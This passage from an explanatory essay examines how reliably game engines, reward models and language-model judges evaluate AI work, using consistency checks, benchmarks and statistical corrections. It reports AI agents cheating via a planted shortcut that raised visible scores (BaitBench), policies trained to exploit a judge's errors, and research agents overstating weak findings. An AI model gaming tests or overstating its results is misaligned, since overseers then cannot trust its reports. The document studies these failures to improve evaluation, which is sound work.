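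With the strong network, accuracy first rose and then fell as the researchers increased the search from 100 to 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move at about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with more visits. In another, where only one move wins, nearly all visits beyond 25,600 went to a losing move. KataGo's estimates barely distinguished winning moves from losing ones in these puzzles, so extra search gave it little useful information. Chance may explain part of the fall, since each of the 22 original puzzles counts for 4.5 percentage points. As with best-of-N, though, a test at one amount of search doesn't show that a larger amount is safe.

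Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from the 126 positions in the second row of the table. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of these games. A single losing move is decisive against a perfect opponent, so a small error rate per move adds up to a larger chance of losing over a whole game.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The optimal strategy has been public since 1901. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even on each of their moves.

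For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 counters are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Removing two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every column has an even number of 1s, so this move wins.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. With seven heaps, the move that the network considered most probable was optimal barely more often than a random move. Yet the program had become better at beating its own earlier versions, and its rating against them rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

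Networks have trouble with Nim because the winner depends on whether a count is odd or even. If we cover one heap, the visible heaps usually give no information about who is winning. In chess or Go, we can often get a fair idea of who is ahead from part of the board, so an approximate evaluation can still be useful.

The network's value estimates for seven heaps were right only slightly more than 50% of the time, which Zhou and Riis treat as chance. But only about 6% of all positions in this game are lost for the player to move. A network that called every position a win would be right about 94% of the time, so the trained network did far worse unless the researchers balanced wins and losses in their sample. A tester has to know how common each answer is to interpret an accuracy figure.

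These programs had small networks and used at most 100 simulations per move, so larger ones might do better. Still, a general training method failed to find the optimal strategy for a game where that strategy is simple, so success in chess or Go may not carry over to other games.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of skill that matter for certification. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert finds the best move in every position. Suppose Nim starts with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player can win by taking the heap of 2, because the opponent must then move with an even number of heaps left, and each remaining move removes one heap. A program that has learned only this opening move is a champion. But in a position with the heap of 2 and 57 heaps of 1, it may choose wrongly between taking one counter and taking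 two.

### From solved to unsolved positions

A single mistake in a solved position disproves the claim that a program finds the best move everywhere. Improvements from training and search in solved endgames are also likely to carry over to other positions to some extent, because they appear in many different endgames and the same network and search handle the full board. Strange failures also occur outside endgames. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela overlooked a forced checkmate in five moves, even after searching more than a million positions.

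The error rate is much harder to extrapolate to positions with more pieces. Positions with few pieces are solved because they are small, which also makes them easier to search. Leela made no mistakes on 54,031 three-piece positions, but at its five-piece error rate it would have made about 46.

We can't extend the trend to the full board of 32 pieces either. With 400 simulations, the error rate rose 25-fold from four pieces to five. If it kept rising by that factor with each piece, it would be about 2% with six pieces, 54% with seven and above 100% with eight. The increase must therefore slow down before the full board, but these results don't show where.

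The test positions also differ from those in real games, because Haque and colleagues tested every position of an endgame once, including many that no sensible game would reach. A program may do better in real games than in this test, because it has trained on positions like those in real games. It may also do worse if opponents steer the game towards its weaknesses, as the adversaries trained against KataGo did. A program can be a champion despite making mistakes in positions it avoids, but those mistakes matter when people use it to analyse arbitrary positions.

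A small change in the error rate per move can greatly change how many games contain a mistake. If a player makes 60 decisions per game and errs in 0.086% of them, about 5% of games contain a mistake. At an error rate of 1%, about 45% do. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that each decision offers a chance to go wrong, neither of which is quite true in chess. But it shows why a developer needs a good estimate of the error rate in unsolved positions before making a claim about whole games.

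Testers can check the inference by using a program's error rates with three, four and five pieces to predict its rate with six, then comparing the prediction with the rate measured against a tablebase. They can do the same for seven pieces. A correct prediction would support extrapolating one step further, but going from seven pieces to 32 would still be a large step. Testers also have to make sure that the program doesn't look up the answers. Leela can use tablebases during play, and with them switched on it would get a misleading perfect score, as the Awari programs did.

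### Checking an evaluation against itself

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compares a program's scores for positions that must have the same true value. The paper applies four checks to Leela, with 400 positions searched per evaluation.

- Mirrored positions: White gets Black's pieces and Black gets White's, and the other player moves. Only the colours have changed, so the score for the player to move should stay the same.
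- Rotated boards: Without pawns or castling, the rules are the same in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score.
- Forced moves: If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the value of the position.
- Recommended moves: If the program's chosen move really is the best one, playing it should leave the score unchanged, apart from small changes as the end of the game gets closer.

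The researchers applied the rotation check to 200,000 artificial positions and each of the other checks to 400,000 positions from the middle of strong human games. Scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the researchers compared them from the same player's point of view. The table shows how often Leela's scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
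|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated boards | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a strong human game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

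Stockfish failed more often than Leela on most of the checks. Its scores changed by more than 0.25 after 5.1% of recommended moves and in 4.7% of mirrored positions. The comparison is not exact, because Stockfish gives a score of 1 or −1 as soon as it rates a result as very likely, which makes the differences between its scores larger.

Eight times as much search reduced Leela's failures on recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 7, depending on the size of the difference. Deliberately looking for failures was much more effective than random sampling. In a version of the rotation check with 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of boards, while a program that repeatedly altered the boards with the largest differences found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. The failure rate in a random sample is therefore a poor guide to what someone could find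 by looking for weaknesses.

### Failures and passes

A failed consistency check proves there is an error even when nobody knows the right answer, just as a reward model must be wrong if it scores two equally good answers differently. If a board scores 0.6 and the same board rotated scores 0.1, at least one score is off by 0.25 or more, but the check doesn't show which. When the check compares the scores before and after a recommended move, both scores could be right if the program recommended a blunder.

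A pass proves much less, because an evaluator can make the same error on both positions. A program that scores every position 0 passes all four checks, even though its scores are useless. If KataGo overrates a doomed group of stones in every orientation, rotating the board will not reveal the mistake.

Some programs pass a check because of how they prepare the board. Before evaluating a position, a program could turn the board so that the player to move is always at the bottom, and swap the colours to match. It would then give mirrored positions the same score, however bad that score was. A low failure rate on a check that compares those scores would therefore not be evidence that the program evaluates positions well.

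The recommended-move check looks more demanding because, like the Bellman residual, it connects each position to the next, but it covers only the moves the program recommends. If a program passes the check exactly at every move of a game against itself, its first score equals the final result, so it correctly predicted how its own game would end. Every score can still be wrong if both sides overlooked the same winning move.

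Small differences can also add up. A change of 0.05 per move allows a total drift of 4 over 80 moves, counting both players' moves, on a scale only 2 wide. The first score could therefore be completely wrong even if every comparison stayed within 0.05.

Consistency also doesn't measure playing strength. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural network and the other with an older, handwritten evaluation, and gave each enough search to play about as well as Leela. The neural network version changed its score by more than 0.25 after 5.1% of recommended moves, and the handwritten version after 1.6%. The handwritten version needed about 50 times as much search to reach the same strength. When the researchers gave both versions the same smaller amount of search, the handwritten version was no longer more consistent, so the extra search probably accounted for most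 of the difference.

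## Checking language-model judges against trusted labels

Researchers check a language-model judge on tasks such as legal advice and essay writing by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, usually from people, because no database of perfect answers exists for these tasks. Premise 4 holds only if the labels are right and the judge agrees with them as well on the behaviour the developer wants to certify as it did in the check.

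### What the benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, pairs each prompt with a good reply and a bad one. A reward model is correct when it scores the good reply higher, so random guessing is correct about 50% of the time.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real chatbot users, and a reward model usually has to find the one good reply among four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The table shows how the researchers decided which replies were good.

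| Subject | Prompts | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Two language models, where they agree |
| Exact instructions | 160 | A program that checks the instruction |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a check by hand |
| Staying on topic | 495 | Bad replies answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Several right answers | 102 | A check by hand |

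Some of these labels are much stronger evidence than others. A program can verify with certainty that a reply avoids the letter "u". On factual accuracy, a judge is scored on whether it agrees with two other language models, so an error that all three share counts as correct. Malik and colleagues checked only some of these labels themselves.

The prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", test for the fault that gave Djokovic and Farah such different scores. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right answers' scores.

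*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses labels from people and programs rather than language models. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a chatbot with a reward model built from people's preferences.) One part of the paper's benchmark, PPE, contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compared replies from 20 chatbots. The other part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which a program can mark right or wrong. Given a right and a wrong Python program, the reward model InternLM2-7B chose the right one only 44% of the time. In the programming test by Gui and colleagues, best-of-32 with the same reward model did worse than a random pick.

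### From benchmark scores to results

Developers want to know whether a reward model that scores well on a benchmark will also produce good results in use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one chatbot, on seven standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

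That is a strong result, but the 113 reward models varied widely in quality, so much of the correlation may come from telling poor reward models from good ones. A similar effect occurred when Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each prompt. The correlation is weaker evidence that the best model on the list is better than the second best. Choosing among 16 answers also rarely reaches the extreme scores where errors are most harmful.

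Benchmark scores predicted the results of training less well. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with 17 different reward models, using a standard reinforcement learning method. The chatbot started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly 60. But the results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the chatbot, or when its training prompts differed from the chatbot's. Some of these mismatched reward models had top benchmark scores, yet often failed to improve the chatbot at all. A developer who picks the highest-scoring reward model may therefore do worse than one who picks a mediocre model that matches the chatbot's base model and training prompts.

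Frick and colleagues tested nine popular reward models with high scores on *RewardBench* by having people judge chatbots trained on their preferences. Each reward model picked preferred replies to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which. After 12,190 votes, the best chatbot had a rating of 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine finished slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Among these nine reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores correlated with lower chatbot ratings.

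PPE predicted the outcome better, with a correlation of 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared a dozen measures on a dozen kinds of prompt against the same nine outcomes. The measure that came out best probably looks better than it is, because picking the highest of many noisy results favours those that were high by chance.

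A reward model's agreement with individual votes predicted the outcome of training fairly well, but its accuracy in ranking the 20 chatbots overall predicted almost nothing. Mistakes on individual replies can cancel out in an overall ranking, but they still affect training because the chatbot learns from individual replies.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if its verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if its verdicts are right. A judge that always picks the longer reply is reliable, but it is wrong whenever the shorter one is better.

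Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, ran two tests on the same 102 items from *RewardBench 2*. The two judges were both versions of the open model Qwen. In the first test, each judge was given two identical copies of a good reply, where the right verdict is a tie. In the second, it was given the good reply and a bad one of similar length. With neutral instructions, the judges picked the good reply 82% and 87% of the time. With stricter instructions, this fell to 59% and 79%. The first test did not reveal these differences, because neither judge ever preferred one copy to the other under either set of instructions.

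In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 identical pairs with ordinary text. The researchers then showed it 60 pairs of replies that met the same requirements in different words, with each pair in both orders. For 58 pairs, it chose the reply in the same position both times, so its verdict depended on the order.

A judge can also pass overall but do poorly on the kind of prompt a developer needs it for. In a run with 485 items, another Qwen model passed the researchers' thresholds for both tests. But on prompts with exact instructions, it picked the good reply in only 58 of 154 cases when it had the stricter judging instructions. Ties counted as misses, so this doesn't show that it did worse than guessing.

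### Stress tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests a judge on altered copies of answers. The tool changes the layout, paraphrases the text, makes it longer or shorter, or rewrites it so that the right verdict is reversed. The researchers, from the RAND Corporation, tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four models. One benchmark consists of essays marked from 1 to 6. The other two, HarmBench and FORTRESS, mostly need a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is harmful.

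| Change | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (three versions) | 35% to 53% | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer text | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Verdict reversed | not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally disturb judges more than paraphrases do. The essay results support this only weakly. The judges gave the expected mark to only 38% of unchanged copies, so most of their failures on essays with a new layout probably have another cause. A judge that always gives an essay 4 when the expected mark is 3 fails all these tests, even though its marks are stable. The figures therefore mix reliability with validity. The HarmBench results are better evidence, because the judges did worse with each of the three new layouts than with unchanged copies. On FORTRESS,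 paraphrases disturbed the judges more than layout changes did.

The most worrying figure is the 50% for reversed verdicts on FORTRESS. The researchers rewrote those answers so that the right verdict changed, and the judges failed to give the new verdict half the time. All the percentages are rough, however, because each benchmark supplied only 10 original items for these tests.

The tool can also alter the records of AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers made 16 records that broke the rules and 16 that followed them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of the good records. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and wrongly flagged 4 good records. Each judge made 6 mistakes, but a developer who wants to catch dangerous behaviour would much prefer Gemini's. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest judge,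 made only 3 mistakes. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but a developer would have to rerun the tests to find out.

### Long lists of rules

Developers often give a judge a long list of rules and ask whether a reply breaks any of them. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. They asked each judge about the whole list at once, then about each rule separately. A reply that breaks one rule also breaks the list, so the two methods should give the same result. The results conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

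The judges were nearly always more lenient when given the whole list of rules. In one conversation, a user asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep, and the chatbot said it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about advice in regulated fields such as medicine, but found none when given the whole list.

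When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the separate ones, so the conflicts were not just errors in combining verdicts. But the judges now passed replies on rules that the same replies had failed when the judges saw those rules alone. Requiring a verdict on each rule reduced the conflicts for three judges and increased them for two. Training a judge to be consistent worked better, as did rewriting the rules to clarify how they relate.

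The study measures consistency and doesn't establish which of the conflicting verdicts were right. Part of the increase in conflicts with longer lists may come from false alarms in the separate checks. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of checks, and the errors are independent, then 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm for 68% of replies that break no rules, compared with 4% for two checks. Even a judge that always assessed the full list correctly would therefore conflict with its separate verdicts more often as the list grew. Whichever verdicts are right, the lesson for premise 4 is that a developer who has checked a judge one rule at a time doesn't know how accurate it is with the full list.

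### When two judges agree

Without trusted labels, a developer may check whether a second judge agrees with the first. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how far such agreement can be trusted. They gave seven AI agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent had cheated in each run. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs.

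Part of any such agreement comes from chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judges found cheating in a little over half of all runs. Two judges giving random verdicts at those rates would agree about 51% of the time, so κ is high, at 0.87. On one of the three tasks, cheating was rarer, and one judge found it in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. They still agreed 86.4% of the time, but chance would produce about 72% agreement, and κ was only 0.52.

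The researchers also asked people to label 31 runs, concentrating on hard cases. They excluded 6 that a person or a judge had found unclear. On the remaining 25, each judge matched the human label 19 times. The two judges gave the same label on 23 of the 25 runs, but the human label was the opposite on 5 of those 23.

These numbers don't estimate the judges' accuracy on all 1,258 runs, because the sample was small and not random. They do show that two judges from different companies can make the same mistake. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 6.4% means their average error rate is at least 3.2%. Their agreement doesn't set an upper limit on that error rate, and neither does the agreement of a third judge, GLM-5.2, which matched the first two on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs.

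### How good the labels are

Human labels contain mistakes too, and these can make a judge look worse or better than it is. The most accurate judge that Frick and colleagues tested was a combination of several language models. It agreed with 68.6% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, not counting ties. Suppose that 80% of votes go to the better reply. A perfect judge would then agree with only 80% of votes. A judge that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the voters, would agree with

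0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of them, because it also agrees when both are wrong. A measured 68% may therefore belong to a judge that is right much more often. Mistakes that voters and judges share have the opposite effect, as they do with gold models.

Collecting several labels for each reply can reduce random mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A majority doesn't help with mistakes that most people make, such as believing a popular medical myth. On questions where people reasonably differ, such as how blunt a reply to a grieving person may be, the majority label records only what most of the labellers preferred.

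With a limited budget, more labels per reply means fewer replies. Suppose a developer can pay for n replies with k labels each. The estimated average quality then has a variance of

(B + W/k) / n,

where B is the variance in quality between replies and W is the variance between labels for the same reply. Take 600 labels, B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. With one label for each of 600 replies, the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points. With three labels for each of 200 replies, it is about 5.7. For an average, it is therefore better to label more replies once. To find out whether a judge is right about individual replies, a developer needs several labels for at least some of them, since a single label can't show whether the judge or the labeller made the mistake.

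### Correcting a judge's average

Expert labels can be too expensive to collect for every reply. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) mentions rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. At that rate, labelling 10,000 replies at six minutes each would cost $500,000, while labelling 200 would cost $10,000. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, combines a judge's scores on many replies with trusted labels for a few.

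Suppose a judge accepts 82% of 10,000 replies. Experts label another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same source. They accept 70% of these, while the judge accepts 80%. The judge was 10 points too generous on the labelled replies, so we subtract 10 points from its average on the large set:

0.82 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.72.

The corrected average is unbiased even if the judge is bad, because any error the judge adds to the first number is also, on average, in the 0.80 that we subtract. Like the adjustment that Landesberg and Narayan used, this method corrects an average but does not help anyone choose between two replies.

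The confidence interval has to allow for chance in both sets. With N replies that only the judge has scored and n labelled replies, the standard error is

√( Var(judge's score) / N + Var(label − judge's score) / n ).

Suppose that, among the 200 labelled replies, the judge accepts 24 that the experts reject and rejects 4 that they accept. Counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, the difference between label and score is −1 in 24 cases, 1 in 4 cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.13. The variance of the judge's scores on the large set is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15. The standard error is then

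√(0.15/10,000 + 0.13/200) ≈ 0.026,

and the 95% interval is 0.72 ± 0.05, or 0.67 to 0.77. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled replies. Having the judge score another million replies would barely narrow the interval.

The 200 labels alone would give an estimate of 0.70, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.76. Without the judge, the developer would need about 316 labels to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one. The judge therefore saves about 116 labels here, though even a good judge can save only a limited number.

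A bad judge can make the interval wider. If it wrongly accepted 40 of the 200 replies and wrongly rejected 20, the correction would still be 10 points, but the margin of error would be 7.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the labels alone. The developer can avoid this by giving the judge's scores less weight or by ignoring them.

Unell and colleagues instead save labels by choosing which replies people label when estimating how well a judge agrees with people, for example by correlation. Their method draws 20 random sets of replies, measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on each, and has people label the set where this agreement is closest to its value on the full data. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with labelling a random set. The method is useful for comparing judges during development, but it assumes that agreement between models is a good guide to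 agreement with people. A certificate also needs a stated probability of error. Prediction-powered inference gets one from random sampling, whereas Unell and colleagues aim for a more accurate estimate rather than a guaranteed interval.

### Labels for the behaviour in question

The guarantee applies only to replies from the policy that produced the labelled ones. Suppose the developer trains the policy against the judge, and the judge accepts 90% of the new policy's replies. If the developer reuses the old correction of 10 points, the estimate is 80%, with an interval from about 75% to 85%. But training favours replies that the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge may overstate the new policy's acceptance rate by 25 points. The true rate would then be 65%, well below the interval. Collecting more labels for the old policy's replies would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

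The labelled replies have to come from the final policy, on prompts like those it will receive in use. If the policy uses best-of-N, they have to be sampled from the replies that best-of-N selects. The developer has to choose the replies at random and must not have used their labels to select the policy or improve the judge. If the policy or what users ask later changes, the developer needs new labels.

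When all this holds, 0.67 to 0.77 is a valid interval for the share of replies that these experts would accept. That share is an average, so it doesn't guarantee the same quality for every kind of question. If one question in ten is about drug doses, an acceptance rate of 30% on those and 77% on the rest would still give an overall rate of 72%.

The lower end of the interval can serve as the lower bound L in a certificate. The labels provide no upper bound on the optimum. The policy's acceptance rate is at most 33 points below 100%, but if the experts accept any reply without a serious mistake, even a policy whose replies were all accepted could be giving adequate answers where much better ones were possible.

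## Judging work that exceeds the judge's own ability

Comparing a judge with experts works as long as the experts can tell good work from bad. The hardest case for premise 4 is behaviour better than anything the evaluator, or the people who labelled its data, could produce. A developer may test a judge on thousands of students' proofs and find it accurate. A new model may then write proofs that few professional mathematicians could find, which are unlike any in the test.

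### Checking and doing

The usual reason for optimism is that checking work is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap. Where it is large, a weak judge can evaluate a much stronger worker.

Formal proofs are the clearest example of a judge checking work it could not have produced. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody has to trust whoever found the proof, because the program has checked it.

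Checking a proof shows only that it is correct. The proof may be 300 pages long when a 10-page one exists. Ruling out a much shorter proof would require showing that none exists, which is usually far harder than checking the proof already found. Similarly, anyone can check the arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, but the check doesn't rule out an arrangement of 594.

A research plan is much harder to check. Suppose a model proposes a three-year programme to find a treatment for a rare disease. A reviewer can easily confirm that the budget adds up and that the trial has a control group. But whether the plan will work depends on facts that nobody knows yet. To judge whether it is close to the best plan, the reviewer would also have to think of better plans the model might have missed. That is much the same work as writing a plan, so checking the plan is not much easier than producing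 it.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how badly a weaker judge can mislead. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and marks a model's answer as wrong whenever it differs from its own. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 of the other 30, so its true score is 80. Model B gets the same 70 right and 25 of the other 30, so its true score is 95. Model A's answers differ from the judge's on 10 questions and Model B's on 25, so the judge gives A 90 points and B 75.

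The judge reverses the ranking in this way whenever the models are right on every question that it gets right. Real models don't fit that pattern exactly, but Llama 3 70B still ranked ten leading models of 2024 very differently from their true order on a multiple-choice test, even though 79% of its own answers were right.

High agreement with the truth does not guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. A judge that agrees with the true verdict on 95% of each model's answers could still overstate one model's score by 5 percentage points and understate another's by 5. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 10 percentage points.

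Developers can correct a judge's average score with trusted labels, as in prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at its task, the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many answers it scores.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 of the 1,000 answers. If the judge rejects k of the wrong answers, it mistakenly accepts the other 100 − k. Its remaining k mistakes must be rejections of correct answers. So half of the answers it rejects are correct, whatever k is, and a rejection raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to only 50%.

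The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With the judge's help, each label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without it. In the most favourable case, k = 100, the judge rejects every wrong answer along with 100 good ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 1,000 labels do the work of 1,800. With k = 50, ρ² is 0.20, and they do the work of about 1,250. In general, if the model's error rate is f, a judge that is no more accurate has a ρ² of at most (0.5 − f)/(1 − f). This approaches 0.5, and the saving approaches a half, only as the model becomes nearly perfect.

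The proof assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the developer draws the labelled ones at random, and that the corrected estimate has no bias. The limit matters most when judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. If checking is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model, and the limit loosens. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to 20 labels used without a judge.

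Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one where experts compare chatbot replies. The saving was nearly always less than half, and the exceptions came when a strong model judged a weaker one. The models they tested date from 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses. It also applies to human judges, so labels from crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model save little.

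The theorem also assumes that someone can supply true labels. If the experts can't evaluate the model's work either, the developer has no true labels with which to correct the judge.

### Grading competition proofs

In March 2025, four experts with long experience of mathematical competitions graded models' proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's competition, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform for tracking models' mathematical ability. The MathArena team had a jury of language models grade the solutions, then reviewed every solution by hand because biases in such judges can distort comparisons.

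Model judges are good at estimating a model's average performance. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The models' average grades from the two sources correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. However, errors on individual proofs can cancel in an average, and the paper still recommends human checks to make sure individual grades are right.

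In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested individual grades on 48 solutions to the 2025 problems. They started with correct proofs and planted errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points out of 7. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a difference of 1.

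Two human experts reached 0.76. All 14 language models stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without these materials. A judge without them has to work out what a correct proof would look like before grading one, as it would with a previously unsolved problem.

The sample is small, and people planted the errors, so a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The direction of the grading errors is still worrying, because a judge that is too generous produces a lower bound that is too high, which is the more dangerous mistake in a certificate. In a closer comparison of four models, each grading every solution 16 times with access to the reference solution, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few.

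Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found in *RefGrader* that models can reliably flag wrong proofs but have trouble deciding how much credit a flawed one deserves. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a common reason. When a proof rests on a false claim, the paper's grader often treats the error as a missing explanation and gives partial credit, even though the whole argument is invalid.

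Experts can still grade proofs at the level of current research, but it takes a great deal of their time. In 2026, the First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems, and the best system scored 6 out of 10, as Castelvecchi reported in *Nature*. According to Scientific American, the project paid expert graders to meet for two days of intensive review, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. A proof earns full marks if it is correct and complete, so a clumsy proof can score as high as an elegant one.

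### Software that passes its tests

Automated tests are another way to check work without being able to produce it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in open-source software, AI systems write fixes and tests check whether they work. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes such projects accept, to review 296 fixes by five models (METR, 2026). Most of the fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told which fixes came from an AI.

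Maintainers are strict and don't always agree. When they reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

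Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed this. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write them to confirm one particular change, so they may fail a different solution that also works. This was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found a valid one for only 1.

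METR's results show that passing a machine check can be a poor guide to whether experts will accept the code. Code that experts accept may also be far from optimal, because a maintainer may approve a fix that takes 2 seconds to run when another would take a tenth of a second. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and the newest model dates from 2025.

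### Research judged by people who know the answer

Open-ended research has no marking scheme or set of tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used unusually well-informed judges. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

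They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but tested their ideas mainly on small, hand-picked or artificial data and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with it.

The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The review tool built into the experiment never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the experts. But it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

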